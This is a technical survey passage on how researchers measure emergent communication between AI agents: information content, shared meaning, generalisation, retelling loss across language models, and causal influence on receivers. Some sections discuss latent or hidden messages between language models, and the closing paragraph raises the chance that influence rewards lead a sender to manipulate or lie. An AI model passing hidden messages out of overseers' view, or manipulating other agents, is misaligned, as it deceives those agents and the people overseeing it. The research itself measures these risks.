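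### Context independence

Some messages consist of several symbols, and an evaluator may want to know whether each symbol stands for one thing. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, proposed context independence for this purpose. The evaluator first lists the concepts that matter in the task, such as colors and numbers. For each concept c, the evaluator finds the symbol m_c that most strongly indicates it, meaning the symbol with the highest P(c|m). The score is the average over all the concepts:

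CI = (1/|C|) Σ P(m_c|c) · P(c|m_c)

where |C| is the number of concepts. A concept scores 1 only if the sender always uses the same symbol for it and never uses that symbol for anything else.

In an example from Bogin and colleagues, a speaker told a listener to collect one, two or three objects of a given color. The speaker always used symbol 7 for yellow. It used symbol 8 only for blue, but for three blue objects it used symbol 9 instead. This language scored 0.74.

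The measure penalizes synonyms, as Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Emergent Language*. In the table, the synonym code scores 0.5 for tools even though none of its symbols is ambiguous. The penalty can be much larger, as it was for a scripted speaker that Bogin and colleagues also tested, which gave each task its own fixed but arbitrary string of symbols. Its messages were unambiguous, but it scored only 0.09 to 0.17.

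Symbols whose meaning depends on the situation also lower the score, even if the receiver can work out what they mean. *Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints* (Główka, 2023) simulated agents whose signals were ambiguous out of context but still allowed nearly perfect communication.

Context independence also has no fixed zero point. A scout that always sends "a" scores 0.5 for tools because "a" goes with each tool half the time, and a scout using the fault code gets the same score. The score depends on the number of symbols and concepts, so Bogin and colleagues advise comparing only languages with the same number of each. An evaluator should also report the score for shuffled labels.

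### Message entropy

Message entropy, H(M), measures only how varied the messages are. In the table, it is zero for a scout that always sends the symbol *a* and 2 bits for one that sends random symbols, though neither scout's messages carry any information. *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020) reports roughly similar entropies for all its training methods, although the teams trained through competition generally had higher speaker consistency.

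Neither conditional entropy, H(M|X) or H(X|M), is enough by itself. A high H(M|X) means the sender uses different messages for the same thing, as with synonyms or random symbols. A high H(X|M) means the messages leave the reader uncertain about X. For example, a scout that always sends the message *a* has H(M|fault) = 0, the best possible value, but H(fault|M) is still 2 bits.

Peters and colleagues describe two scores based on these quantities, 1 − H(M|X)/H(M) and 1 − H(X|M)/H(X). They write that lower values are better, but a perfect one-to-one code scores 1 on both, so higher values are better.

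### Probes

A probe is a classifier that an evaluator trains on some of the logged pairs to read a variable off a message, then tests on the rest. Because the four faults are equally likely, a probe without access to the message is right 25% of the time. A probe given the tool code can reach 50%, and one given the fault code can reach 100%. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review, describes a study that used a recurrent network as a probe to predict agents' actions from their messages.

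A probe's predicted probabilities also give an estimate in bits. Let L be the average of log₂(1/p) on the test messages, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct value. Apart from sampling error, L can't be lower than H(X|M), so

I(M;X) ≥ H(X) − L

If a probe always gives the correct fault a probability of 0.7, then L = log₂(1/0.7) ≈ 0.51, and the message carries at least 2 − 0.51 = 1.49 bits about the fault.

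This shows that the information is in the message, but the receiver may be unable to use it. If the scout uses the fault code and the fixer has learned the tool code, a probe trained on the scout's messages identifies the fault every time, but the fixer gains nothing from them. The probe learned the fault code from labelled examples, which the fixer did not have. A receiver may also understand a message and ignore it, as some of Kharitonov and colleagues' receivers did when they already had the whole number.

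A message may carry information the receiver already has. Lowe and colleagues trained probes to predict a player's action from what its partner could see, once with the player's message and once without it. Leaving out the message barely reduced the accuracy, because the partner could also see the payoffs, which were nearly as informative about what the player would do. An evaluator should therefore train one probe on the receiver's other inputs and another on those inputs plus the message. The difference in accuracy between the two probes is an estimate of how much the message adds.

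### Estimating the information in latent messages

Counting how often each message occurs with each value of X works for the scout's four symbols but fails for latent messages, because two hidden states are almost never identical. Each message then appears once in the log, with one value of X, as in the example of the four repairs, so counting gives the highest possible estimate whether or not the messages are informative.

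One alternative is to train a network T to give high scores to real pairs of messages and values and low scores to shuffled ones. For any such network,

I(M;X) ≥ E_real[T(m,x)] − ln E_shuffled[e^T(m,x)]

where E is an average over the real or shuffled pairs. The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The difficulty is in the last term. A few very rare pairs with high scores can dominate the average of e^T, and a sample of ordinary size may contain none of them.

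McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that every method faces a similar limit. Suppose a method gives a lower bound that is correct with 99% probability, whatever the distribution of the data. From N samples, where N is at least 50, the bound will almost never exceed

2 ln N + 5 nats

The limit exists because a distribution with much less mutual information could have produced a sample that looks the same. With 10,000 samples the limit is about 34 bits, and with a million it is about 47. An evaluator would need a number of samples about 6,000 digits long to guarantee that a message carried the 40,000 bits a hidden state can hold.

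Evaluators can avoid this limit by asking about a simpler variable. The mutual information can't exceed H(X), so a message can carry at most 1 bit about a yes-or-no variable. Zhang and Emu (2027), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, test whether a latent message reveals if the sending model's answer is correct.

Even then, a message such as a KV cache can hold millions of numbers, while Zhang and Emu's test sets had between 40 and 100 problems, so a probe can fit even random labels perfectly. Zhang and Emu therefore use cross-fitting, which splits the data into parts and scores each part with a model trained on the others. They also compare the result with one from shuffled labels.

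They treat their estimates as lower bounds, because a probe may be too simple to find information that is there or may have had too few examples. Compressing the message first makes estimation easier but cannot add information, since I(g(M);X) ≤ I(M;X) for any function g. A result of 0.4 bits therefore means at least about 0.4 bits, and a result near zero may only mean that the probe was too weak. Sampling error can still push an estimate above the true value, and some methods, including one that McAllester and Stratos propose, guarantee neither a lower nor an upper bound.

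Recent tests give no reason to rely on a single method. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) compared three classes of estimators on data with known mutual information, and each class beat the others on some of the data. Reliable estimates may be possible even for large messages. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports them for artificial data with 500 dimensions from as few as 256 samples, provided that only a few underlying factors account for the dependence. Its method also includes a check that flags estimates as unreliable. An evaluator of latent messages can't assume that so few factors are involved, but can create artificial messages with a known amount of information and check whether the chosen method estimates that amount correctly.

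### Choosing the variable

These estimates all depend on the evaluator's choice of X. Lowe and colleagues point out that an agent might use a message to share an observation, to reveal what it has done or to get another agent to act. A message used for one of these purposes can score zero when X is chosen to measure another. If the scout reports only how urgent a repair is, and urgency is independent of the fault type, its messages carry zero bits about the fault type.

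Testing several variables helps, but it also produces false alarms. An evaluator who tests twenty variables unrelated to the messages, and accepts any result higher than 95% of the shuffled results, should expect about one variable to pass by chance. Repeating the test on new data for the variables that passed will remove most of the false alarms.

A useful message can even score zero on the variable the receiver needs. Suppose the scout sends "a" if the right tool is the same as for the last repair and "b" if it is different. The two tools are equally likely each time, whatever came before, so the symbol alone carries zero bits about the right tool. But a fixer that remembers which tool was right last time can choose correctly every time. To detect this, the evaluator has to measure the information that the message adds to what the receiver already knows, I(M;X|K), where K is the receiver's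 knowledge, and which is 1 bit in this example.

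## The semantic level: whether a message has a stable, shared meaning

Weaver's Level B concerns how closely the receiver's interpretation of a message matches the sender's intention. Mutual information does not depend on that interpretation, so it can't measure this match. With learned codes, an evaluator can observe the message but can't directly observe the intention or the interpretation. Peters and colleagues point out that a listener uses its own model of the world to work out a meaning, so that meaning is not a direct copy of the speaker's.

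Evaluators look for signs of a shared meaning. If a message has a stable meaning, the sender should use it for similar things each time, and should usually send similar messages for similar things. A receiver that did not train with the sender should also be able to interpret the message. A code can show one of these signs without the others.

### Using a message for similar things

Suppose the scout reports a leak in a pipe. The leak is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4 meters from the valve, and the scout has only two symbols. In a neighbor code, "a" means a leak at 1 or 2 meters and "b" means one at 3 or 4. In a mixed code, "a" means 1 or 4 and "b" means 2 or 3. Each code carries 1 bit about the position, but "a" in the mixed code could mean either end of the pipe.

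Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, introduced a test that separates the two. They call a code semantically consistent if two situations that get the same message are, on average, more alike than two situations picked at random. If X is the situation, expressed as one or more numbers, and m is the message, this is the same as

E[Var(X | m)] < Var(X)

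The left side is the variance that remains among situations with the same message, averaged over messages.

| | Neighbor code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Bits about the position | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of all leak positions | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Average variance within a message | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Semantically consistent | yes | no |
| Chance of picking the right leak from two candidates | 75% | 75% |
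| Smallest average squared error in estimating the position | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The test also detects a code that changes over time. If the scout uses the neighbor code one day and swaps its two symbols the next, each day's log passes the test on its own. But in the combined log, each symbol appears with all four leaks, and the variance within a message rises to 1.25.

A code that gives every situation its own message passes automatically, so the test is informative only when situations have to share messages. A code also passes if it reduces variance by any amount, so an evaluator should report the size of the reduction. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. Ben Zion and colleagues use ordinary geometric distance, and they note that for images, distance between raw pixels may not reflect how similar the images' contents are.

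### Discrimination and reconstruction games

The last two rows of the table correspond to the two games researchers most often use to train such codes. In a discrimination game, the receiver gets the message and a set of candidates, and must pick the one the sender saw. In a reconstruction game, the receiver gets only the message and must rebuild what the sender saw.

Ben Zion and colleagues proved that the two games reward different things. In reconstruction, the receiver's best response to a message is the average of all the situations that share it. The remaining error equals the average variance among situations with the same message, so reducing the error makes the code more consistent. Every optimal code is therefore semantically consistent, provided the receiver can learn any response and the sender can use at least one consistent code.

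In a discrimination game, the best receiver rules out every candidate for which the sender would have sent a different message, then guesses among the rest. Its success depends on how often each message occurs, but not on which situations share a message. With one wrong candidate, the sender only has to minimize Σ P(m)², which is lowest when all messages are equally common. The mixed code is therefore as good as the neighbor code. Ben Zion and colleagues proved that some discrimination games have optimal codes that are not semantically consistent. The proof assumes that the wrong candidates are random. If the designer always picks wrong candidates from a different category, the best codes group situations by category.

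These results concern optimal codes, and training may not find the strange ones. To check, Ben Zion and colleagues trained pairs of agents on two image sets, Shapes (an object varying in shape, color and position) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Each message had four symbols from a vocabulary of ten. They tested every pair on picking the right image out of 41. A reconstruction receiver rebuilds the image, so they counted the candidate closest to its output as its choice. As a baseline, they assigned images to messages at random, keeping the number of images per message the same.

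| Images | Training game | Right out of 41 | Variance within a message | Variance with random assignment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | reconstruction | 31.6% | 1,334 | 2,555 | 48% |
| Shapes | discrimination | 62.0% | 2,280 | 2,794 | 18% |
| MNIST | reconstruction | 88.0% | 372 | 1,030 | 64% |
| MNIST | discrimination | 78.8% | 1,226 | 1,785 | 31% |

On Shapes, the discrimination pairs found the right image about twice as often as the reconstruction pairs, yet their messages were much less consistent. A high score in a discrimination game is therefore weak evidence of meaning. But even these codes were more consistent than random assignment, so training did not produce codes as arbitrary as the proofs allow. The theory also predicted that discrimination would favor a wide range of messages, but on MNIST the discrimination pairs used about 400 different messages, while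 the reconstruction pairs used about 2,500. These averages come from only five training runs on Shapes and three on MNIST.

The proofs help explain an older result that Ben Zion and colleagues mention, in which agents trained on discrimination also did extremely well on images of random noise. Agents that relied on recognizable properties of objects should have had trouble with noise.

### Similar messages for similar things

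Semantic consistency compares only situations whose messages are identical. Ben Zion and colleagues defined a stricter property, spatial meaningfulness, which also compares situations whose messages are close. They proved a similar contrast between the two games for this property, but their experiments on it were inconclusive.

A much more common measure is topographic similarity. For every pair of situations, the evaluator measures the distance between the situations and the distance between their messages. The score is the Spearman correlation between the two lists of distances, which compares their rank orders. It is 1 if more similar situations always have more similar messages, and close to 0 if the messages are unrelated to the situations.

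For example, suppose the scout uses two symbols to report which part has failed and whether the repair is urgent.

| Situation | Orderly code | Crossed code |
|---|---|---|
| pump, urgent | aa | aa |
| pump, can wait | ab | ab |
| fan, urgent | ba | bb |
| fan, can wait | bb | ba |

Four situations make six pairs. The distance between two situations is the number of attributes that differ, and the distance between two messages is the number of positions where their symbols differ.

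| Pair | Attributes that differ | Symbols that differ, orderly code | Symbols that differ, crossed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| pump urgent, pump can wait | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pump urgent, fan urgent | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| pump urgent, fan can wait | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| pump can wait, fan urgent | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| pump can wait, fan can wait | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| fan urgent, fan can wait | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The orderly code scores 1 and the crossed code scores −0.5, although both identify every situation. The orderly code is compositional, meaning that each part of a message stands for a part of the situation. In the crossed code, the second symbol's meaning depends on the first, so "b" means "can wait" after "a" and "urgent" after "b".

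Four messages are far too few for a real test. Eight of the 24 ways to assign these four messages to the four situations get a perfect score of 1, so a random code would get one a third of the time.

Positional disentanglement tests more directly whether each position stands for one attribute. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) computes it as the average over positions of

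(I₁ − I₂) / I₁

where I₁ is the mutual information between the symbol in that position and the attribute it is most informative about, and I₂ is the same for the runner-up. A position that is uninformative about every attribute counts as 0. The orderly code scores 1. The crossed code scores 0.5, because its first symbol identifies the part and its second symbol, taken alone, identifies nothing.

### Objections to topographic similarity

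A code can have structure and still score low. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* points out that people can describe the same picture in very different words, so different messages can have the same meaning. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) raises the same objection to topographic similarity and positional disentanglement. A language that scores high on these measures is very likely to be compositional, but both count ordinary variation, such as synonyms, as a lack of compositionality.

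The score also depends on how the evaluator compares messages. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) notes that the definition leaves this choice almost entirely open. Researchers usually count the edits needed to turn one message into the other, which makes "A and B" look different from "B and A". Bag-of-symbols disentanglement avoids this problem by ignoring symbol order.

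Other measures of compositionality often disagree. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) split learned messages into their smallest meaningful pieces and found that each piece tended to have just one meaning, which suggests some compositionality. But the size of the meanings had no obvious correlation with topographic similarity. *CtD* (2026) compared five other measures and found clear differences between them, including one that gave a perfect score on a dataset that was not compositional.

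### Whether compositional codes generalize

Researchers value compositionality partly because a compositional code should work for new combinations. A fixer that has learned the orderly code from three of the four situations can work out the fourth. The evidence from trained networks is mixed. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) reports that Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between how compositional a code was and how well it generalized. New listeners learned the more compositional codes more easily, however, even when their networks had a different design. Ben Zion and colleagues also found little or no correlation between compositionality and success at discrimination. High topographic similarity is therefore better evidence that a code will be easy to teach than that it will cover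 new situations.

Anand and colleagues had two language models from different providers develop a code without any change to their weights. The sender saw an object written as four letters from an eight-letter alphabet and described it with twelve symbols from a two-symbol alphabet. The receiver tried to pick the object from eight candidates, and both models were told only whether the choice was right. After each batch of rounds, a separate program rewrote each model's prompt. The resulting code also worked for objects that had never come up, even without a record of earlier rounds.

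In this code, each letter has its own block of three symbols. Changing one letter can change one, two or three symbols, so topographic similarity stays below 1 even though the code is perfectly compositional.

A harder version used three letters from an alphabet of six and messages of only eight symbols, too few for a separate block per letter. The basic system did little better than guessing. After Anand and colleagues changed the training, some runs found a code that treats the whole message as one number. Such a code generalizes because the receiver can calculate the message for a new object. But similar objects can have very different messages, just as adding 1 to binary 0111 gives 1000 and changes every digit.

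### Compositionality and displacement in foraging agents

Most of these measurements come from games in which agents only send and receive messages. *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that also had to move. Two agents on a 5-by-5 grid each saw only the nearby squares and the value of one of two items. They succeeded if they both picked up the more valuable item at the same time. At each step, an agent could send one of four symbols.

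To measure compositionality, Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues computed topographic similarity between an agent's symbols over a whole game and the positions and values of the items. Among agents that trained only with others, topographic similarity rose with group size and leveled off at about six agents. Among agents that also practiced with copies of themselves, a group of two scored highest. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues warn that this group's code may have been fitted too closely to one partner, which topographic similarity cannot detect.

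They also tested for displacement, the ability to refer to things that are not here and now. In a second game, two items appeared at different times while the agents were frozen in place, and the agents later had to collect them in order of appearance. The agents could exchange messages only while standing next to each other. A simple probe, trained on 3,500 message sequences and tested on 1,500 others, predicted with better-than-chance accuracy when and where the items had appeared. The messages therefore carried information about past events, but a probe cannot show that the partner interpreted them the same way.

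### Understanding by new partners

The same agents succeeded without a common code. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues paired each agent with its usual partner or another member of its group, and then with a copy of itself. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similar different agents' messages were in the same situation.

| Training | Success with others | Success with a copy | Similarity of messages |
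|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 98.7% | 6.5% | 0.22 |
| Two agents that also practice with copies | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.60 |
| Three agents | 97.7% | 94.4% | 0.53 |

In the pairs without extra practice, each agent understood its partner's code but not its own. One agent might send "a" for an item on the left while its partner sends "b", and each can still learn what the other means. With three agents, each has to understand two partners, so a common code becomes the easier solution.

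Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues combine the two success rates into a score called interchangeability, defined as success with others divided by success with a copy. They treat high values as good, but by that definition the agents that failed with their own copies would score about 15 and the others about 1. Dividing the other way round gives about 0.07 and 1, which fits their interpretation.

Different codes are not always a fault. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (Lin, Huh and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that each learned to send messages from which they could rebuild their own observations, and to interpret the messages of others. These agents consistently outperformed the comparison methods, though they did not have to use the same symbols for the same things. An evaluator who finds that two agents use different symbols should check whether each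 can interpret the other's.

The stricter test pairs agents that have not trained together. The evaluator trains several sender-receiver pairs separately, swaps their receivers, and compares the new pairs' scores with those of the original pairs. This test revealed the private codes in Kondylidis and colleagues' groups.

Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, tried to train agents that could communicate with strangers, meaning agents they had not trained with. In their game, a teacher and a student first see the same three observations, and the teacher sends one of five symbols with each. Then the teacher alone sees one of the three again and sends another symbol, and the student has to name the observation. Agents that had learned by playing with copies of themselves were always right with those copies, but they scored 39%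 with strangers, close to the 33% expected from guessing. They had memorized a fixed code and ignored the teacher's demonstration.

Cope and Schoots then shuffled the symbols at the start of every game, so that each "a" might arrive as "d" until the game ended. This made a memorized code useless, and success with strangers rose to 96%. Another method replaced individual symbols at random during the game. Success with strangers reached 98% when the replacement probability was 0.3, but only 49% when it was 1, because the teachers never learned to send a different symbol for each observation.

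These agents had learned to pick up a new code, so a symbol kept its meaning for only one game. Without the demonstration, a stranger would again have to guess. An evaluator who reports success with strangers should therefore also report what the strangers could learn from each other before the test.

In *Drawing with Strangers*, Kim (2026) tested whether agents could understand drawings by agents from a separately trained group. The sender drew a few lines to describe an image, and the receiver had to pick an image of the same kind from ten. Kim calls the success rate zero-shot mutual intelligibility. The rate can depend on which group sends, because one group may understand another's drawings better than the reverse.

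Agents trained in larger groups had more success with strangers. Kim stopped training each group at the same level of success among its own members, so better performance within the group does not explain the increase. With larger groups, drawings from different groups were more alike and looked more like the images. A drawing that resembles its subject gives a stranger a clue that an arbitrary symbol doesn't, so the result may not apply to arbitrary symbols.

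### What survives when language models retell a text

Language models already share a language, so a new partner can usually make sense of their messages. But part of the meaning can get lost as one model passes it on to another. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, measured this loss with a version of the telephone game. They wrote a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 details in it, such as names, numbers, quotations and expressions of doubt. They gave the article to a language model and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent, and so on for 100 retellings. They ran the whole chain 100 times.

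On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 retellings. The name of the city survived every time, dates 35% of the time and vote counts 30%. Expressions of doubt and people's claims had a half-life of one retelling, so these losses matter even in short chains. A councilman's warning that the budget was likely to increase could disappear or turn into a plain statement that it would increase.

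Retelling can also make a text sound less certain. In another experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very hesitant to absolutely certain. Their certainty scores initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 retellings, nearly all had converged on about 4.4, so the hesitant versions had become more confident and the confident ones more cautious. A reader at the end of the chain could hardly tell how certain the original writer had been.

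How much of an argument survives also depends on what else is in the message. One argument against inviting a controversial speaker to a university was that the visit might damage the university's reputation. When the text contained only this argument, 38% of its main ideas survived, compared with 15% when the text also contained three other arguments.

Embedding similarity, the usual automatic check, would have missed much of this. Embeddings place texts on similar topics close together. Ghafouri and Ferrara used them to compare each retelling of the library article with the original, and the similarity was still about 0.78 at the end, when two-thirds of the details were gone. An evaluator should instead list the details that matter and check for each one.

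All the chains used one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and other models may keep different details. The model was instructed to give the important parts, so leaving out a minor date was not a misunderstanding. Turning a possibility into a fact is a clearer failure at Level B, because the next reader believes something the original writer did not mean.

### Why readable words do not settle the meaning

An evaluator who reads a text message learns what the words would mean to a person, but the receiver may interpret them differently. Suppose two language models have trained together as scout and fixer, and the scout has learned to write "urgent" whenever the repair needs the screwdriver. The fixer always picks the right tool, but anyone else who reads the messages will think they are about priorities. The evaluator can discover this by checking whether the cases marked "urgent" were more urgent than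 the others, or by testing whether a language model that knows only the ordinary meaning of the word can pick the right tool from the messages.

Conversely, a code can look like nonsense and still have a meaning that people can check. The symbol strings in Anand and colleagues' experiment are unreadable, but the models' prompts contain the rules in plain text. The evaluator still has to test whether the models follow those rules, for example by decoding messages about new objects by hand and comparing the results with the receiver's choices.

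Even when both models use words in the ordinary way, they may mean different things by them. A sender might write that a part is "likely" to fail when it puts the chance at 60%, and the receiver might take this to mean 90%. On accounts that define meaning by what a message leads the receiver to believe, this difference is a failure of communication. The evaluator can check for it by asking the sender for its estimate before it writes the message and the receiver for its estimate after reading it. The receiver's answer is still only a report, like Mr. X's assurance that he understood, but the evaluator can compare it with the sender's estimate and may find a misunderstanding that wasn't apparent from the message.

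## The effectiveness level: whether the receiver responds to the message

A scout can send clear, informative symbols to a fixer that ignores them. Measures of the scout's messages can't detect this, because they leave out what the fixer does. At Level C, the evaluator first asks whether the message changes the fixer's behavior at all.

Lowe and colleagues call such a change positive listening. Let π(o, m) be the receiver's policy when it observes o and gets the message m. The receiver shows positive listening if, for at least one message,

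‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0

where 0 stands for an input of zeros in place of the message, and the distance is between the courses of behavior that the two inputs lead to. This definition is as loose as the one for positive signalling, so what matters is how strong the response is.

The input of zeros is a weak point because, as Lowe and colleagues themselves warn, neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they met in training. A receiver that has always had a symbol to read may behave oddly when it gets zeros, even if the symbols never gave it any information. Replacing one ordinary message with another is safer.

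Researchers also use "positive listening" for other measures. Lin and colleagues measure it by the rise in reward when agents get a channel, which mixes whether the receiver responds with whether the response is useful. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it received. But if the fixer can see the fault for itself and ignores the scout, it still picks the wrench whenever the scout sends "a". The classifier then predicts the fixer's choice perfectly, even though the message has no effect on it.

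### Instantaneous coordination

Jaques and colleagues introduced instantaneous coordination (IC) in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. IC is the mutual information between one agent's message and another agent's next action. The evaluator computes it like speaker consistency, by counting how often each message occurs with each action over all rounds, but uses the receiver's actions instead of the sender's.

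Pooling the rounds can hide a response. Suppose the fixer keeps its two tools in two drawers, and someone swaps the tools at random between rounds. The scout uses the tool code, so "a" calls for the wrench and "b" for the screwdriver. The fixer can see where the tools are and always takes the right tool, but the evaluator's log shows only which drawer it opened.

| Arrangement | After "a" | After "b" |
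|---|---|---|
| Wrench on the left | opens left | opens right |
| Wrench on the right | opens right | opens left |

Over all rounds, the fixer opens each drawer half the time after either symbol, so the mutual information between symbol and drawer is zero. Within each arrangement, the symbol determines the drawer, and the mutual information is 1 bit. Lowe and colleagues give a similar example. One player truthfully announces its next move, and the other makes the best reply under payoffs that change at random. The reply depends on the announcement, but IC is zero on average.

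IC can also overstate a message's influence. The fixer that sees the fault and ignores the scout would score 1 bit if the tools stayed in the same drawers, because the fault determines both the symbol and the drawer. A log of ordinary rounds would look the same if the fixer were following the scout's messages. A high IC is therefore not sufficient evidence of positive listening, although Lowe and colleagues list it as such.

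### One-step causal influence

To separate them, the evaluator has to change the message and leave everything else alone. Lowe and colleagues proposed a measure that does this, the causal influence of communication (CIC). Their one-step version covers only the receiver's next action:

1. Set up a test round and fix what each agent observes.
2. For each possible message m, read off the probability p(m) that the sender's policy would send it in this round.
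3. Give m to the receiver and read off the probability p(a|m) of each action a.
4. Multiply to get p(a,m) = p(a|m)p(m), and add these up over the messages to get p(a).
5. Add up p(a,m) log [p(a,m) / (p(a)p(m))] over all actions and messages.
6. Repeat this for many rounds and average the results.

The evaluator again computes mutual information, but this time within each round, and then averages the results. The fixer that ignores the scout scores zero, because it opens the same drawer whichever symbol the evaluator inserts.

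Step 2 causes a problem when the sender is predictable. For any given fault, a scout that strictly follows the tool code would send only one symbol, so p(m) = 1 for that symbol and the formula gives zero even if the fixer obeys every symbol. An evaluator can avoid this by weighting the messages equally or by how often they occur over all rounds. With equal weights for "a" and "b", the fixer with the drawers scores 1 bit in both arrangements.

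Jaques and colleagues point out that a receiver with memory may be reacting to earlier events rather than to the message. A test that changes the message therefore has to keep the receiver's internal state the same, along with everything else.

Two experiments from 2026 found strong responses with this kind of test. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, replacing a symbol while holding the situation fixed changed the probability of the receiver's action by an average of 0.998 across six runs of 100,000 decisions each. The receiver was right 99.9% of the time with the true message and about half the time with a shuffled one. The paper limits its causal claim to this specially designed game and reports an earlier game only as a negative result.

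*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) tested latent messages between language models that refine a whole passage in stages instead of writing it token by token. When the experimenters replaced the fact the sender knew, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases. It chose the answer that matched the new fact in 72.9% of cases and changed to one that didn't match in 16.5%. A larger model switched to the matching answer every time. A receiver may also respond to a message it should ignore. On a set of natural questions, the receiver got 72.6% right without a message but only 46.8% with a message meant for a different question.

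### Signalling without listening

The distinction between positive signalling and positive listening comes from an experiment in which Lowe and colleagues found agents that seemed to communicate but mostly ignored each other. Two agents played matrix games, in which each chose from two, four or eight actions and had a table giving its reward for every pair of actions. Both players could see both tables, and their interests only partly overlapped. Before acting, one player sent a symbol, and the other saw it and sent one back. They had four, six or ten symbols to choose from, depending on the size of the game.

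When the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, the agents didn't learn to signal. They could adapt directly to what the other player usually did and often settled on a single action. Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs at random for every round, which made the other player harder to predict.

The messages now looked meaningful. In games with two actions per player, speaker consistency was about 0.2 nats, compared with 0.001 for random messages. Context independence was 0.41, compared with 0.14. When Lowe and colleagues plotted one pair's policies, they could see that one agent was clearly signalling its next action.

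But changing a message rarely changed what the other player did. CIC was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of the 2x2 games, 97.9% of the 4x4 games and 99.9% of the 8x8 games. To find out where the signals came from, Lowe and colleagues trained new agents in three other ways. The table gives speaker consistency in nats.

| Training | 2x2 | 4x4 | 8x8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
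| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

In the scrambled condition, each agent sent a symbol as usual, but the other agent received one drawn at random. The sent messages still carried about as much information about the sender's next action as they did without scrambling, although they couldn't influence the other agent.

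The cause was that each agent had a single network with one output for actions and another for messages. Learning to choose good actions made the shared layers group situations by the action they called for. The message output used the same features, so its symbols tended to correlate with the actions even if that output had never been trained. Giving messages a separate network removed most of this effect. Lowe and colleagues write that speaker consistency then disappeared completely, but it was still 0.124 in 4x4 games, well above the 0.008 they measured for random messages.

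They found the same pattern when the agents could remember the previous five rounds and learned with a different algorithm. They say this failure could happen wherever messages and actions share layers, which is a common design, but they don't claim that it happens often.

Lowe and colleagues report minimum CIC values of 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303 for the three sizes of game, and describe the minimum as the value when changing the message has no effect. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available symbols. But an ignored message should score zero under the published formula, because p(a,m) then equals p(a)p(m) and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The formula as printed therefore can't have produced these figures. The discrepancy is unexplained, so it is safer to check the released code before comparing other CIC scores with them, as subtracting the minimum may not correct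 them.

The agents' earnings also suggest that they made little use of the messages. In the 2x2 games, agents trained with scrambled messages earned an average of 1.42, and those trained with real messages earned 1.43. The agents also had little to gain from using the messages, which were nearly redundant according to the probes described earlier.

If all the weights on the message input are zero, the receiver can't be responding to the message. This is the only case in which inspecting the receiver's network gives a conclusive answer, because large weights don't prove that it does respond. In the matrix games, the weights on the messages were about as large as those on the payoffs.

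### Rewarding the sender for influence

If agents don't use a channel, a designer can reward them for using it. Jaques and colleagues gave the sender a reward of αe + βc, where e is the reward from the game, c is the sender's influence, and α and β set how much each counts. For each receiver, the influence is

c = D_KL[p(a|m,s) ‖ p(a|s)]

where s is what the receiver sees. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the receiver's action probabilities after the actual message with their average over the messages that the sender might have sent. If "a" and "b" are equally likely and the fixer always obeys, "a" raises the probability of the wrench from 0.5 to 1, so the influence is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The sender's total influence is the sum over all receivers.

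Jaques and colleagues tested this in two games where agents gather apples, and found that it led to more consistent messages and higher team rewards. In one game, the agents did best with α = 0 for the message output, which meant they learned what to send from influence alone.

Even these agents influenced one another only intermittently, and an agent's influence was above its own average in less than 10% of the steps. IC was high at moments of at least average influence, but not over the whole game. A receiver that responds only when a message matters can look unresponsive on average, so an evaluator should also report how influence varies from step to step.

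Jaques and colleagues argue that rewarding influence need not encourage manipulation, because the receiver can ignore any message and learns only from the game's reward. A message will therefore influence it only if listening increases that reward. In their experiments, agents that were more open to influence did tend to get higher rewards. But the researchers concede that this may depend on the agents meeting repeatedly, so that a sender that lies loses its influence. A lie might work if the agents met only once.

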